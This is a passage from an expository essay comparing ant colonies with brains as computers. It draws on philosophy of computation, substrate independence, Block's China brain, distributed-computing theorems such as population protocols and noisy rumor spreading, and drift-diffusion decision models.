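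Putnam's method works on a colony's decision too. Suppose a colony searches for two hours, recruits for an hour and then carries for an hour. Over the same four hours, a nearby rock warms and cools, and its exact physical state never repeats. We can label the rock's states in the first two hours "search", those in the third "recruit" and those in the fourth "carry". Under these labels, the rock has gone through the same steps as the colony. If that is all it takes to compute, we learn nothing about the colony by calling it a computer.

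David Chalmers replied in 1996 that such labels cover only what actually happened. If the cavity had been cramped, the ants would have gone on searching, and nothing in the rock corresponds to that. Chalmers requires a description to hold for every state and input the system could have had, and its separate parts to match separate parts of the object. If a model gives each of 200 ants three possible states, the colony has 3²⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁵. The model's rules have to hold for all of them, while the labels on the rock cover four moments. Piccinini likewise ties computation to a system's actual causal structure. Chirimuuta notes that Piccinini's account is meant to count laptops, and arguably brains, as computers, but not dinner plates or tomatoes.

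These conditions exclude the rock, but Shagrir argues in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that a single object could meet them for several complex automata at once. If running the right automaton is enough for having a mind, one object might then have two minds. This isn't a problem for studying swarms, because the same ants can choose a nest and defend a territory at the same time. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, accepts that computation is always something an observer ascribes to a physical system. Even so, an experimenter can make a nest cavity worse and see whether the colony's behavior changes as the computational description predicts. Cutting the wire to a thermostat's sensor is the same kind of test, and the rock fails tests of this kind.

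### What a system can afford

The weak form of substrate independence is the claim that different materials can perform the same function. Two mousetraps made of different materials prove this for catching mice. The strong form is the claim that any material will do in practice. Few people would defend the strong form outright, but people rely on it when they infer from the mathematics of what networks can compute that real ants could do the same.

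In 2022, the philosopher Paul Thagard argued against substrate independence on the basis of energy use. A Turing machine has an endless tape and no power supply, so the theory of what such machines can compute leaves out both time and energy. Real systems must obtain energy and use it for sensing, processing and acting, and how much they need depends on their materials. Thagard concludes that information processing also depends on its material. He admits that the argument is not strictly deductive, because A may depend on B and B on C without A depending on C in the same sense.

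A program that uses ten times as much power on an old computer is still the same program, so a difference in energy use does not by itself make a difference in function. It does when the system becomes too slow or uses too much energy to do its job. For example, recognising a predator an hour late does not help an animal escape. Thagard's argument therefore refutes the strong claim but not the weak one. For an ant colony, it implies that signal speed limits the problems the ants can solve together. Slow signals are good enough for choosing a nest over several hours, but not for dodging a bird.

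Chirimuuta builds on Thagard's argument with a more exact idea, which she calls practical medium independence. A system has it if some formal description accounts for everything the system is known to do and people could feasibly implement that description in a fundamentally different material. In theory, Charles Babbage's mechanical computer could run Microsoft Word, but nobody could build one big and fast enough. Artificial neural networks run on silicon, but they reproduce only some of what a brain area does, partly because they leave out its chemistry. A model that included the chemistry might do better, but scaling it up to a whole circuit would be impractical.

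She thinks evolution will have made brains practically dependent on their material, because processing information this way takes fewer resources. Suppose someone uses an arm to send signals. If only "up" and "down" count, the arm carries one bit. If the receiver can distinguish 16 angles, the same arm carries four bits, but the code relies on how an arm moves and will not transfer to a lamp that is either on or off. Her post *The Case Against Medium Independence* (2024) makes the point with a flock of sheep moving on a hillside. It adds that a digital machine also has to use resources to keep its other physical properties from interfering, for example by running fans to stop it overheating.

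Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, describes a similar case in silicon, in which Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on natural selection to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on their components' positions relative to the power supply. Others depended on room temperature, which Thompson tried to correct by evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures. Ants are also products of selection, so their colonies probably exploit incidental physical properties too. For instance, how quickly a scent evaporates may determine how long ants follow a trail.

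Zoe Drayson has defended medium independence against such arguments. She says that to compute is to implement a formal system, and that a formal system is not tied to any material, even if a brain uses particular physical properties to implement it. Williams's *Two senses of medium independence* helps explain why the two sides misunderstand each other. "Medium-independent" can refer to a mathematical object, which has no material, or to a description of a physical thing that leaves out its material. Drayson's defence works for mathematical objects, but a biologist who leaves the ants' legs out of an equation describing a colony has not shown that the legs make no difference to the colony.

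Chirimuuta requires a description to account for everything the system is known to do. This standard suits her main target, the idea that a digital computer could reproduce human intelligence by copying the brain's algorithms. It is too strict for someone who wants to reproduce one function, since robots that copy how ants choose a site don't need to copy how they raise larvae. She also acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail they can omit, and cites a very simple model of the visual cortex that performed surprisingly well compared with a detailed one.

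### Whether organisms go beyond algorithms

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that no algorithm can do everything an organism does. Their argument is about affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an animal's surroundings offer it, whether good or bad. An engine block can drive a car, hold down papers or crack a coconut, and they say nobody can list all its uses in advance or deduce one from another. In their view, a program has only the categories its design gives it, so it can never find a use that those categories did not already imply. They argue that organisms can find such uses because they build and repair themselves, and so have goals of their own that make some things matter to them.

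Roli and colleagues think that giving the program a body would not help. A robot built to open a coconut might bump into the engine block and register that it was hard and sharp. But it could not distinguish this discovery, which is progress, from nudging the block to the left, which is not. They also consider the objection that machine learning finds patterns nobody put there, and reply that people still choose the variables and the measure of success.

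The argument is weakest in its step from uses to algorithms. Roli and colleagues concede that a program could work out the coconut trick if it knew that the block had hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. A program that can reason from hardness, weight and shape does not need a list of an engine block's uses, even if such a list is impossible. They also cite mathematical discovery as an insight that no algorithm can supply, but AI models running on ordinary computers have since proved open conjectures, so the example now counts against them. A critic in the online discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* disputes their claim that an AI system's actions never stem from the history of its internal organisation, since a language model's trained weights are a product of its history.

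Their evidence from artificial life is better. In computer simulations such as Tierra and Avida, digital organisms compete and evolve, and some become parasites, but the simulations tend to stop becoming more complex after a point. This fits their argument, although it also fits the simpler explanation that the simulated worlds were too small. If they are right about organisms, an ant colony should be able to exploit some opportunities that no robot swarm could. Researchers would have to specify the opportunity before the test, because otherwise, if a robot succeeded, anyone could say that its program had already implied the answer.

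In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines*, Bongard and Levin (2021) object that people who contrast life with machines are thinking of old machines, which engineers designed part by part and whose behaviour they could predict. Engineers now let algorithms evolve their designs, and nobody can explain a large neural network by examining one connection. Bongard and Levin's own xenobots fit neither category well. An evolutionary algorithm searched for fast-moving clusters of simulated frog cells, and researchers then used microsurgery to build the best designs from living skin and heart muscle. The living clusters had ordinary frog genes and moved without a nervous system.

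Bongard and Levin admit that some differences between living things and machines remain for now. In living things, parts at every scale have goals of their own. For example, a swarm of tadpoles swims in a circle that keeps nutrients flowing past their gills. Meanwhile, each tadpole competes with the rest, the organs of its head rearrange themselves into a frog's face, and its cells keep their own chemistry steady. Engineers do not yet build machines this way, so a robot swarm may match a colony's behaviour but recover less well when its parts fail.

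However, their new definition of a machine is too broad to settle the dispute. It includes domesticated animals and plants, and does not require a machine to be physical. A sheepdog is a machine by this definition, so calling an ant colony one would convey very little. Levin's approach in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* is more useful. He treats words such as "machine" and "mind" as proposals for how to deal with a system, which experiments can show to be good or bad. A biologist can move an ant colony by picking it up, or by opening a better cavity nearby and letting the scouts find it. If the colony then moves itself, it has responded to information, whichever word the biologist uses for it.

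### A nation in place of a brain

In 1978 Ned Block described a thought experiment in which a whole population does the work of a brain. In the usual telling, each person in China, which then had about a billion inhabitants, plays the part of one neuron. They signal to one another by two-way radio, following simple rules, and together control an artificial body for an hour. If the rules are right, the nation has the same functional organisation as somebody's brain, so a functionalist should say that it has the same mental states. Block found it hard to believe that the nation would feel pain, beyond whatever its people felt, and concluded that functionalism leaves something out.

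Functionalists can answer that intuition is a poor guide here, because a mass of cells in a skull looks no more promising. Hofstadter made much the same point with Aunt Hillary. In practice, a billion people would be too few, since a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. They would also be too slow. Some neurons fire a hundred times a second, while a person with a radio might send one signal a second. At that rate, an hour of thought would take more than four days, and the artificial body could not react in time to catch a ball. This is Thagard's objection again. It shows that the nation could not keep up with a brain, but leaves open whether it could feel anything.

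Block's thought experiment has no bearing on whether a group can solve problems. He stipulates that the nation controls the body just as the brain would, so if the brain could solve a puzzle, the nation could too. The thought experiment also does not show that ant colonies have minds. A functionalist would credit the nation with a mind only because it is organised like a human brain, and no ant colony is organised that way. The people in Block's story also follow rules that somebody gave them, so the nation is a computer even by Brette's strict definition, which a wood ant colony does not meet.

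Putnam's 1967 account of pain requires that a creature capable of feeling pain not consist of parts that could each feel pain in the same way. He added this condition to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain. Block thought the condition arbitrary. He imagined tiny intelligent beings whose craft gradually replaced the particles in a person's body, and saw no reason why the person should stop feeling anything. If Block is right, the fact that bees have their own brains does not rule out a mind for the swarm, but his argument gives no reason to believe the swarm has one.

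### Consciousness and problem-solving

Seth distinguishes intelligence, which is about what a system can do, from consciousness, which is about whether being that system feels like anything. He is willing to call an ant intelligent if it learns its way home across a desert. He also defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. On this view, a robot swarm could not have experiences but an ant might, even if the robots and the ants always chose the same nest.

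Seth's case includes a reply to another thought experiment, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes, so it seems odd to suppose that their experience fades during the process. Seth doubts that such parts are possible. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals in the brain by passing freely through cell membranes, so silicon neurons would have to detect it in an unfeasible number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful chemicals, which makes signalling hard to separate from staying alive. Jaeger has argued similarly, and in Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026) he discusses why people could not seamlessly replace themselves with machine parts.

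Ants in a colony are much easier to replace with artificial substitutes than neurons in a brain. Ants are separate bodies that influence one another through a limited range of contacts and scents, so a substitute has to reproduce those signals but not most of what goes on inside an ant. This is presumably why mixed groups of insects and robots can reach joint decisions. A liquid brain such as a colony may therefore depend less on its material than a solid brain does, at least for functions that rely only on interactions between its members.

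Seth also remarks that nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts the weather. He concludes that simulating a brain would produce consciousness only if computation is enough for consciousness, which is the point in dispute. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* answers that a simulated calculator really adds. Both examples are right, but choosing a nest is more like adding than raining. A program that receives real measurements of two cavities and picks the better one has made a real choice, although it has not moved the ants to the new nest.

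Seth largely accepts this. He says that because intelligence is about doing, a sufficiently accurate simulation of it may count as real intelligence. He leaves open whether some kinds of intelligence depend on living material in ways that no computer could adequately simulate. Such a dependence would affect the study of swarms, but his case for biological naturalism does not establish it. To show it, researchers would have to find a task that living groups can do and artificial ones cannot, however well built.

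Several replies to Seth question how he connects consciousness with life. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes his conclusion but thinks he was probably wrong to rely on predictive processing, the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about what causes its sensory signals. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and unexpected abilities in very simple systems, as reasons to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

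In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel describes a version of biological naturalism that makes a claim about behaviour. It holds that familiar kinds of computers lack some biological feature, such as a metabolism, and therefore cannot reach a level of sophistication that consciousness requires. Schwitzgebel does not find this entirely compelling. Unlike a claim about experience alone, however, observation could prove it wrong if an ordinary computer reached that level.

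## What has been proved about groups of moving agents

If a system's material does not limit what it can do, mathematicians should be able to prove that swarms and neural networks can solve the same problems. Gershenson relies on his computing networks to support this claim in *Intelligence as Information Processing*, but the paper that introduced them contains no such proof. Computer scientists have proved other theorems about simple moving agents, and some show what a group gains or loses when its members move.

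### One definition for neurons, ants and particles

*Computing Networks* (Gershenson, 2010) defines a computing network, C(N, K, a, f), as a set of nodes N and edges K that an algorithm a uses to compute a function f. It then describes three kinds of program in these terms. One is the artificial neural network, in which the nodes are units that add up weighted inputs and pass on a result. The edges carry the weights, which a learning algorithm adjusts.

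Marco Dorigo and colleagues based ant colony optimisation, a method of finding short routes, on pheromone trails. Its nodes are places and its edges are the trails between them. Simulated ants walk from place to place, choosing trails partly at random but favouring those that are short or have a lot of pheromone. The algorithm then lets some pheromone evaporate from every trail and adds more to those on good routes. In particle swarm optimisation, which James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart based partly on flocks, each node is a "particle" whose position stands for a possible solution. The particles keep changing speed and direction according to the best solutions that they and their neighbours have found.

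In this version of ant colony optimisation, the ants travel between nodes like signals, while the trails strengthen and fade like the connections between neurons. Gordon instead compares the ants to neurons, which makes each ant a node. Gershenson also treats each insect as a node in discussing models of nest choice. His definition allows both arrangements because it requires so little of nodes and edges.

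He conjectures that the three kinds of program are equally powerful, since a programmer could build a neural network in which an ant colony program computes each unit's output, or the reverse. He says a formal proof is "beyond the scope of this paper", but in his conclusion he treats the similarity as proven, and he repeats the claim in his 2021 paper.

Two systems can fit the same definition without being equally powerful. One of Gershenson's examples is a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Under a set of rules known as Rule 110, such a row can carry out any computation. If every cell always keeps its colour, the row cannot, but it is still a computing network by his definition. The idea of building one program out of another is sounder, but it concerns programs on ordinary computers, and nobody doubted that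 a computer could run all three. To learn anything about insects, researchers have to specify what the members of the group can remember, sense and tell one another.

### Marks as memory

A turmite is an imaginary ant on an endless grid of squares, each holding a symbol. It reads the symbol on its square, replaces it, turns left or right, and moves on. The best-known turmite, Langton's ant, dates from 1986 and uses only black and white. *Nontrivial Turmites are Turing-universal* (2017) proves that any turmite whose turns depend on the symbols it reads can simulate any Turing machine. Biologists call coordination through marks in the environment stigmergy, and here the marks are the symbols on the grid, which store nearly all the memory.

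The proof requires someone to fill the endless grid beforehand with a pattern that acts as a circuit for the turmite to walk through. Brette's objection about the pile of electronic components therefore applies, because the turmite could compute anything given the right pattern but cannot create that pattern itself. Real colonies and brains also lack a Turing machine's endless tape, so strictly speaking neither can do everything a Turing machine can, and universality is a poor test of whether they are alike. It is more useful to ask how much a group can do with a given amount of memory and time.

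*Computational Power of a Single Oblivious Mobile Agent in Two-Edge-Connected Graphs* (Inoue, Kitamura and colleagues, 2022) examines what an agent can compute when it walks around a network of n places and can leave a note at each. It builds on the researchers' earlier result that an agent with one bit of memory, plus notes of a few bits at every place, can do whatever an agent with about n bits of memory can do. In a network of 1,000 places, notes can therefore replace roughly 1,000 bits of the agent's memory, although the agent needs more steps for the same task.

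An agent with no memory does worse, because it loses all information whenever it moves. If two parts of the network are joined only by a single path, it cannot carry any information across. But Inoue and colleagues found that a loop solves this problem. To carry one bit to a neighboring place, the agent can go there directly to mean 0 or the long way round the loop to mean 1. The entrance it arrives by then shows which bit it carried. They proved that where every path is part of some loop, an agent with no memory can do everything a one-bit agent can, if each place has slightly more storage. It may need a number of steps that grows with the square of n for each step of the one-bit agent.

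Physical objects can serve as marks in place of written symbols. *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents* (2018) describes an agent that stores information in the positions of a few pebbles, which it moves along as it walks.

Marks also let several searchers divide up the work. Suppose ants leave a nest to find food at an unknown place D steps away. One ant walking in a spiral needs about D² steps, and the best possible time for k ants is about D + D²/k steps. With D = 100 and k = 10, that is about 1,100 steps instead of 10,000. *Optimal and Resilient Pheromone Utilization in Ant Foraging* (2015) argues that ants cannot search this fast without pheromones, even if every ant is as capable as a Turing machine. The ants in the model are identical and never act at random. If the ants ahead have left no marks, the next one sees just what they saw, so it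 walks the same path. The argument would not hold for ants that set off in random directions, and real ants are neither identical nor so predictable.

The marks in these models are also more informative than real ones. *A locally-blazed ant trail achieves efficient collective navigation despite limited information* reports on *Paratrechina longicornis*, an ant species whose workers carry large loads home together while other ants lay scent marks around them. On open ground, each mark carried about 1.39 bits of information on the direction of the nest, compared with three bits for a mark that always identified the right one of eight compass directions.

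### Counting by meeting in pairs

In many groups, members have no marks to rely on and learn only from those they happen to meet. The standard mathematical model of this is the population protocol, which Dana Angluin and colleagues introduced in 2004. Each agent is in one of a few states and has no name. Agents meet in pairs, and a fixed table determines their states afterwards. Together they must answer a yes-or-no question about the numbers they started with. In the original example, tiny sensors carried by a flock of birds have to work out whether more than 5% of the birds have a raised temperature.

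*Playing With Population Protocols* (Bournez, Chalopin and colleagues, 2009) gives a protocol for majorities that needs only four states. Suppose eight ants each prefer cavity A or cavity B, and the question is whether A has at least as many supporters as B. Two of the states are support for A and support for B. The other two are "yes" and "no", for ants that no longer support either cavity but still hold an answer to the question.

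| Who meets | What they become |
|---|---|
| A and B | "yes" and "no" |
| A and "no" | A and "yes" |
| B and "yes" | B and "no" |
| "yes" and "no" | "yes" and "yes" |

Suppose five ants start with A and three with B. Whenever an A meets a B, both give up their preference, so A's lead stays at two. After three such meetings, two ants support A, none support B, and six answer either "yes" or "no". Supporters of B can turn a "yes" into a "no", but once they are gone, nothing can. Each remaining "no" becomes a "yes" when it meets an A or a "yes", so the group ends with two As and six ants in the "yes" state. If four ants had started on each side, the last A and the last B would have left a "yes" behind when they met, and it would have spread to everyone.

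The same four states work for 5,001 ants against 5,000, although no ant counts anything. The protocol requires only that the meetings are fair, which roughly means that whatever stays possible eventually happens. Fairness alone doesn't limit how long the group will take. The ants also cannot tell when they have finished, which would be a problem for a colony that has to start carrying its larvae at some point.

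In *The Computational Power of Population Protocols*, Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues proved that when any two agents may meet, such groups can answer semilinear questions and no others. A question is semilinear if the set of starting numbers for which the answer is yes can be generated from a finite list of points by adding fixed steps any number of times, or by combining several sets made this way. For example, starting at (0, 0) and repeatedly adding (1, 0) or (1, 1) generates every case in which A has at least as many supporters as B. Semilinear questions can involve adding, comparing and checking remainders, so a group can also find out whether its numbers are odd. The sick-bird question is semilinear because it compares 20 times the number of sick birds with the size of the flock, and 20 is fixed.

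No population protocol can decide whether the number of red agents equals the number of blue agents times the number of green agents. This limit holds for any fixed number of states, as long as the same protocol has to work for groups of every size.

Angluin and colleagues also examined meetings in which only one of the two agents learns anything. If agents observe others without being noticed, the group can count supporters only up to some fixed limit. It can find out whether at least ten ants support a cavity, but not whether cavity A has more supporters than cavity B. Checking for a quorum only requires counting to a fixed number, so it needs less communication than a majority vote. This may be one reason why quorums suit insects, since an ant can judge how crowded a cavity is without exchanging messages. The theorem does not show that evolution favoured quorums for that reason.

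### What names, memory and fixed partners add

A group can answer harder questions if its members have names or more memory. In *Homonym Population Protocols*, Bournez, Cohen and Rabie (2016) worked out the cases between agents with no names and agents with a different name each. In these cases, some agents share a name and are called homonyms. Each agent can remember a fixed number of the names it has come across. They also filled a gap in earlier results about agents with varying amounts of memory. The table combines both sets of results for a group of n agents, leaving out constant factors.

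| What the agents have | What the group can do |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of names, or a fixed amount of memory each | Semilinear questions only |
| Memory that grows more slowly than log log n | Semilinear questions only |
| About (log n)ʳ names, for any r above 0 | The work of a Turing machine whose tape is some power of log n long |
| Memory of about log log n bits each | The work of a Turing machine whose tape is some power of log n long |
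| About nᵋ names, for any ε above 0 | The work of a Turing machine with a tape of about n log n cells |
| A different name for every agent | The work of a Turing machine with a tape of about n log n cells |
| Memory of S bits each, where S is at least about log n | The work of a Turing machine with a tape of about n × S cells |

These Turing machines may make guesses, and they count as answering "yes" if any series of guesses leads to that answer. If agents share a name or have none, the answer also must not depend on which of them holds which piece of the input.

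For 10,000 agents, log n is about 13 in base 2, and log log n is a little under 4. If each agent had 13 bits of memory, the group would have a tape of roughly 130,000 cells. An ant that can learn its way home across a desert surely remembers more than 13 bits, so poor memory is unlikely to limit a real colony to semilinear questions. This does not show that any colony uses its ants' memories as one long tape. The machines in the table run on rules designed for the purpose, and biologists have no reason to think that ants follow such rules.

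A leader helps mainly with speed. In the simplest way to choose one, every agent starts as a leader, and whenever two leaders meet, one steps down. In a group of 10,000 that meets at random, it would take an average of about 50 million meetings among the whole group for the last two leaders to meet. Angluin and colleagues describe earlier work showing that without a leader, a randomly mixing group of n agents can answer any semilinear question in a number of meetings that grows slightly faster than n². With a leader from the start, the number grows only slightly faster than n. Random meetings also let the group imitate a simple computer that stores a few numbers and can multiply, if a small chance of error is acceptable, and a leader makes this much faster too.

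Lasting connections can increase what a group is able to compute, as well as its speed. Angluin and colleagues report that groups in which any agent can meet any other are the weakest, because any connected network of agents can simulate them. If each of n agents can interact only with a few fixed neighbours, the group can organise itself into a memory of about n bits, even though the agents have no names and only a few states each. This is the clearest mathematical support for the distinction between solid and liquid brains, because it shows that very simple agents can compute more together when their partners are fixed than when they move freely.

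In the table, however, agents that mix freely but have unique names can do the work of a tape of about n log n cells, which is more than the n bits available to nameless agents with fixed partners. Whether members can tell one another apart therefore seems to matter more than whether they stay still. Neurons tell one another apart through their wiring. Most encounters in a colony are anonymous, so ants would have to get the same benefit in another way, such as from marks or from meeting in particular places.

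### Colonies as distributed algorithms

These theorems come from the theory of distributed computing, which studies many processors that work at the same time, each with only the information that reaches it. Nancy Lynch, who helped found the field, writes in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025) that her group turned to biology around 2012. The group has applied the same approach to insect colonies that search for food, divide up tasks or move to a new nest, and to networks of spiking neurons that must select one winner among several inputs. She reports that the insect models agree with biologists' observations and might suggest a few new experiments, but she calls the work preliminary.

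*Distributed House-Hunting in Ant Colonies* (Ghaffari, Musco and colleagues, 2015) models *Temnothorax* ants, which live in small cavities and have to agree on one of k possible nests. The paper proves that n ants need time that grows at least as fast as log n, whatever rules they follow. It also gives two methods. One reaches this speed but includes some steps unlike anything ants do. The other uses a very simple and natural rule and takes time of order k log n. Doubling the colony therefore adds only a little to the time, while doubling the number of nests could double it under the natural rule. Biologists could test this, although the time real ants take also depends on how far apart the nests are.

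This work usefully compares a colony to a network of computers, and the comparison doesn't require the colony to resemble a brain. Lynch's methods apply to both brains and colonies because both consist of many parts that act on local information. Her field is also well suited to proving that something is impossible. She explains that such proofs are very hard for a single computer but feasible for a distributed system, because each part has much less information.

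### How noise slows a rumour

An impossibility result of this kind concerns a few ants that know something the others need to know. In *Limits for Rumor Spreading in stochastic populations*, Boczkowski, Feinerman and colleagues (2017) consider n agents, of which s are sources that know whether the right answer is 0 or 1. In every round, each agent sees the message displayed by one other agent, chosen at random. If no agent misreads a message, the answer reaches everyone in about log n rounds, because the number of agents that know it can grow by a constant factor each round.

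Now suppose that an agent may misread any message as any other, with a probability of at least δ. The number of rounds then has to be at least of the order of

nδ / (s²(1 − 2δ)²).

With 10,000 agents, one source and δ = 0.2, the formula gives 2,000 divided by 0.36, or about 5,600 rounds, while log n is about 13. Both figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the time grows but don't predict it exactly. The formula describes the time before even one particular uninformed agent can be right with a probability of two thirds.

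Noise slows the group so much because an agent sees almost the same thing whether the answer is 0 or 1. Given the same history of observations, the uninformed agents behave identically in both cases. An agent's next observation can differ only if it happens to look at a source, which has a probability of s/n, and noise doesn't corrupt the message. The probability of seeing a given message therefore differs between the two cases by about ε = s(1 − 2δ)/n, which is 0.00006 in the example. Telling two such similar processes apart takes about δ/ε² observations, or about 56 million here. Even if all 10,000 agents pooled their observations, they would collect only 10,000 a round and need about 5,600 rounds.

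The agents in the proof are far more capable than any insect. They have unlimited memory and computing power, synchronised clocks and names that nobody misreads, and they know everything about the group except who the sources are and what the answer is. The bound therefore holds for any colony whose communication meets the assumptions, whatever rules its members follow. This makes the result much more relevant to real animals than a theorem about what simple agents can do with a clever protocol, which a colony might not follow.

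The formula's result depends heavily on the number of sources. With two sources instead of one, it falls from 5,600 rounds to 1,400, and with 100 it is less than one round, which is too low to be useful. The formula is therefore more relevant when a few individuals bring in news, and much less so when a group chooses a nest after many scouts have inspected the options.

### Ways around the bound

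Lasting connections are one way around this limit, because a partner that stays put can repeat the message or wait for a reply. With δ = 0.2, a listener who hears a signal with two possible values eleven times from the same partner and goes with the majority will be wrong only about 1% of the time. *Limits on reliable information flows through stochastic populations* (Boczkowski, Natale and colleagues, 2018), the published version of the same research, notes that connections between neurons are also very noisy, but that brains are reliable partly because their wiring is stable and has plenty of duplication. Rock ants get some of the same benefit when they move house. An ant that knows the way leads another to the new nest, and the two keep touching as they walk. This takes much longer than a brief touch of antennae, but the follower learns the route well enough to lead another ant.

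It also helps if agents never mistake anything else for the signal. Suppose uninformed agents display a neutral message that nobody ever misreads as "0" or "1". Any agent that sees a "1" can then trust it and display it too, so the news again spreads in about log n rounds. An alarm pheromone works like this, because an ant releases it only if it has sensed danger or the alarm itself. If agents can recognise a source but may still misread everybody else, the minimum falls only to the cube root of the original bound. That is about 18 rounds for 10,000 agents, but it grows much faster than log n as the group gets larger.

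In *Breathe before Speaking*, Feinerman, Haeupler and Korman (2013) studied agents that send messages to one another at random instead of looking at one another. Each message is a single bit that noise may flip, but an agent that hears nothing knows that nobody has spoken to it. If every agent passed on its first message at once, the information would soon be little better than chance. At the noise level of the earlier example, a message that has passed through 13 agents is right at most 50.1% of the time. In their solution, agents wait for a while after first hearing a message, so that they do not spread poor information too early. Later, the agents take majority votes among the messages they receive, which turns a slight bias towards the correct answer into near certainty. At the same noise level, the process takes on the order of 150 rounds for 10,000 agents. Feinerman and colleagues stress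 that their model does not represent any particular biological system.

Agents that mix at random and have no reliable signal can still spread information faster by observing more of the group. If each one sees h others per round, the bound falls by a factor of h, so 5,600 rounds become 56 when h is 100. D'Archivio, Korman and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and Robust Information Spreading in the Noisy PULL Model*, found simple protocols that come close to this limit. In one of them, all the uninformed agents display 0 for a while and then 1 for just as long, while the sources display the true answer throughout. Each agent counts the 1s it sees in the first period and the 0s it sees in the second. Misreadings add about equally to both counts, so the sources give the true answer a slight advantage, which the agents then amplify through majority votes. When each agent sees about n others per round,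 where n is the size of the group, the process takes about log n rounds.

This could matter for ants that carry a load together. An ant gripping the load presumably feels the combined pull of all the others, which is closer to sampling the whole team than to meeting one nestmate at a time.

### Recruitment in desert ants

Boczkowski and colleagues tested the noise bound on the desert ant *Cataglyphis niger*, using recordings from an earlier experiment. When one of these ants finds food that is too big for it, it returns to the nest to fetch help. The experimenters tethered food just outside an artificial nest, so that no ant could bring it in, and filmed the small entrance chamber. Ants there met one another almost at random. An ant seemed to convey only its speed before contact, and the ants could not reliably tell a recruiter from a passing nestmate.

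In the 2017 version of the analysis, the researchers sorted the speeds into four messages and estimated δ at about 0.2 from 64 interactions. In the 2018 version, they used three messages, because finer divisions made no measurable difference to the ants' responses, and estimated δ at about 0.3 from 278 interactions. With three messages, δ is at most one third, and a message carries no information at that value, so both versions describe very poor communication.

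In 24 experiments with groups of up to about ten ants, a recruiter took longer to find two helpers in larger groups, as the bound led the researchers to expect. If the ants understood recruiters well, it should take no longer in a large group than in a small one, because each ant meets others at roughly the same rate in both. The comparison with computers can supply this prediction, which came from a theorem about distributed systems. The comparison with brains would not, because the prediction depends on a way in which ants at the nest entrance differ from neurons.

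The evidence is still fairly weak. The bound describes what happens as groups become very large, and ten ants is a small group. Ants in larger groups could also be slower to leave for another reason, such as a tendency to wait for others to go first. The researchers inferred δ from how fast the receiving ants moved afterwards, so an ant that read the message correctly but responded differently each time would look as though it had misread it.

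A more exact test is not possible with these numbers either. In the 2018 version of the formula, the number of possible messages replaces the 2 in (1 − 2δ). For three messages, the noise-dependent part of the formula, δ/(1 − 3δ)², is 30 at δ = 0.3 and about 11 at δ = 0.28. A small error in measuring how ants respond would therefore change the predicted minimum almost threefold.

Random mixing also describes a crowded entrance better than it describes a whole nest. *Time-Ordered Networks Reveal Limitations to Information Flow in Ant Colonies* found that ants moved away from their starting positions more slowly than a random diffusion model predicts, which led to long delays between interactions. Information should therefore spread through such a colony more slowly than it would if the ants mixed freely. But ants that stay in one part of the nest are more likely to meet the same neighbours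 again, which could give them some of the advantages of fixed connections.

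## Mathematical models shared by brains and insect colonies

Neuroscientists and insect biologists use closely related equations to describe how brains and colonies choose between two options. These equations describe what real animals seem to do, whereas the theorems about simple agents concern what a group could compute if it followed the right rules. Most of the terms in the equations stand for something an experimenter can measure.

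### How a brain may weigh evidence

In a standard decision-making experiment, a monkey watches moving dots on a screen and looks left or right to report which way most of them are going. Suppose each glimpse favours the correct answer with a probability of 0.6. A single glimpse is poor evidence, so the monkey has to combine several and eventually stop.

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, a rule for when to stop observing and decide. The observer divides the probability of each observation under one hypothesis by its probability under the other, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. The observer decides as soon as the total reaches an upper or a lower threshold. In the example, each glimpse moves the total up or down by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the monkey decides once one direction leads by a fixed number of glimpses.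 With a required lead of four, the monkey needs about 13 glimpses on average and gets one answer in six wrong, while a lead of eight takes about 37 glimpses and reduces the errors to one in 27.

The drift-diffusion model is the continuous version of this test:

dx = A dt + c dW

The variable x is the evidence for one option minus the evidence for the other. It drifts towards the better option at an average rate A, but random noise dW, of strength c, makes it fluctuate. The animal decides when x reaches z or −z, and a larger z makes it slower and more accurate. For a choice between two alternatives, the model is optimal in that no other procedure with the same error rate is faster on average. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* points out that this optimality does not carry over to an animal deciding when to leave a patch of food, because the animal is choosing how long to stay.

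In 2001 Marius Usher and James McClelland proposed a model that looks more like the cortex, the leaky competing accumulator. Each option has its own population of neurons, with activity y₁ or y₂:

dy₁ = (I₁ − ky₁ − wy₂) dt + c dW₁

dy₂ = (I₂ − ky₂ − wy₁) dt + c dW₂

Each population receives evidence I for its own option, loses activity through a leak k, and suffers inhibition w from its rival. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows what happens to the difference between them:

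d(y₁ − y₂) = [(I₁ − I₂) + (w − k)(y₁ − y₂)] dt + noise

If the leak is stronger than the inhibition, the difference fades and the animal forgets early evidence. If the inhibition is stronger, an early lead grows on its own, so early evidence counts for too much. When the two are equal, the term in (w − k) vanishes and the difference follows the drift-diffusion model. A brain of this kind can therefore reach Wald's optimum only if evolution or learning has balanced leak against inhibition.

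### Which colonies could reach the optimum

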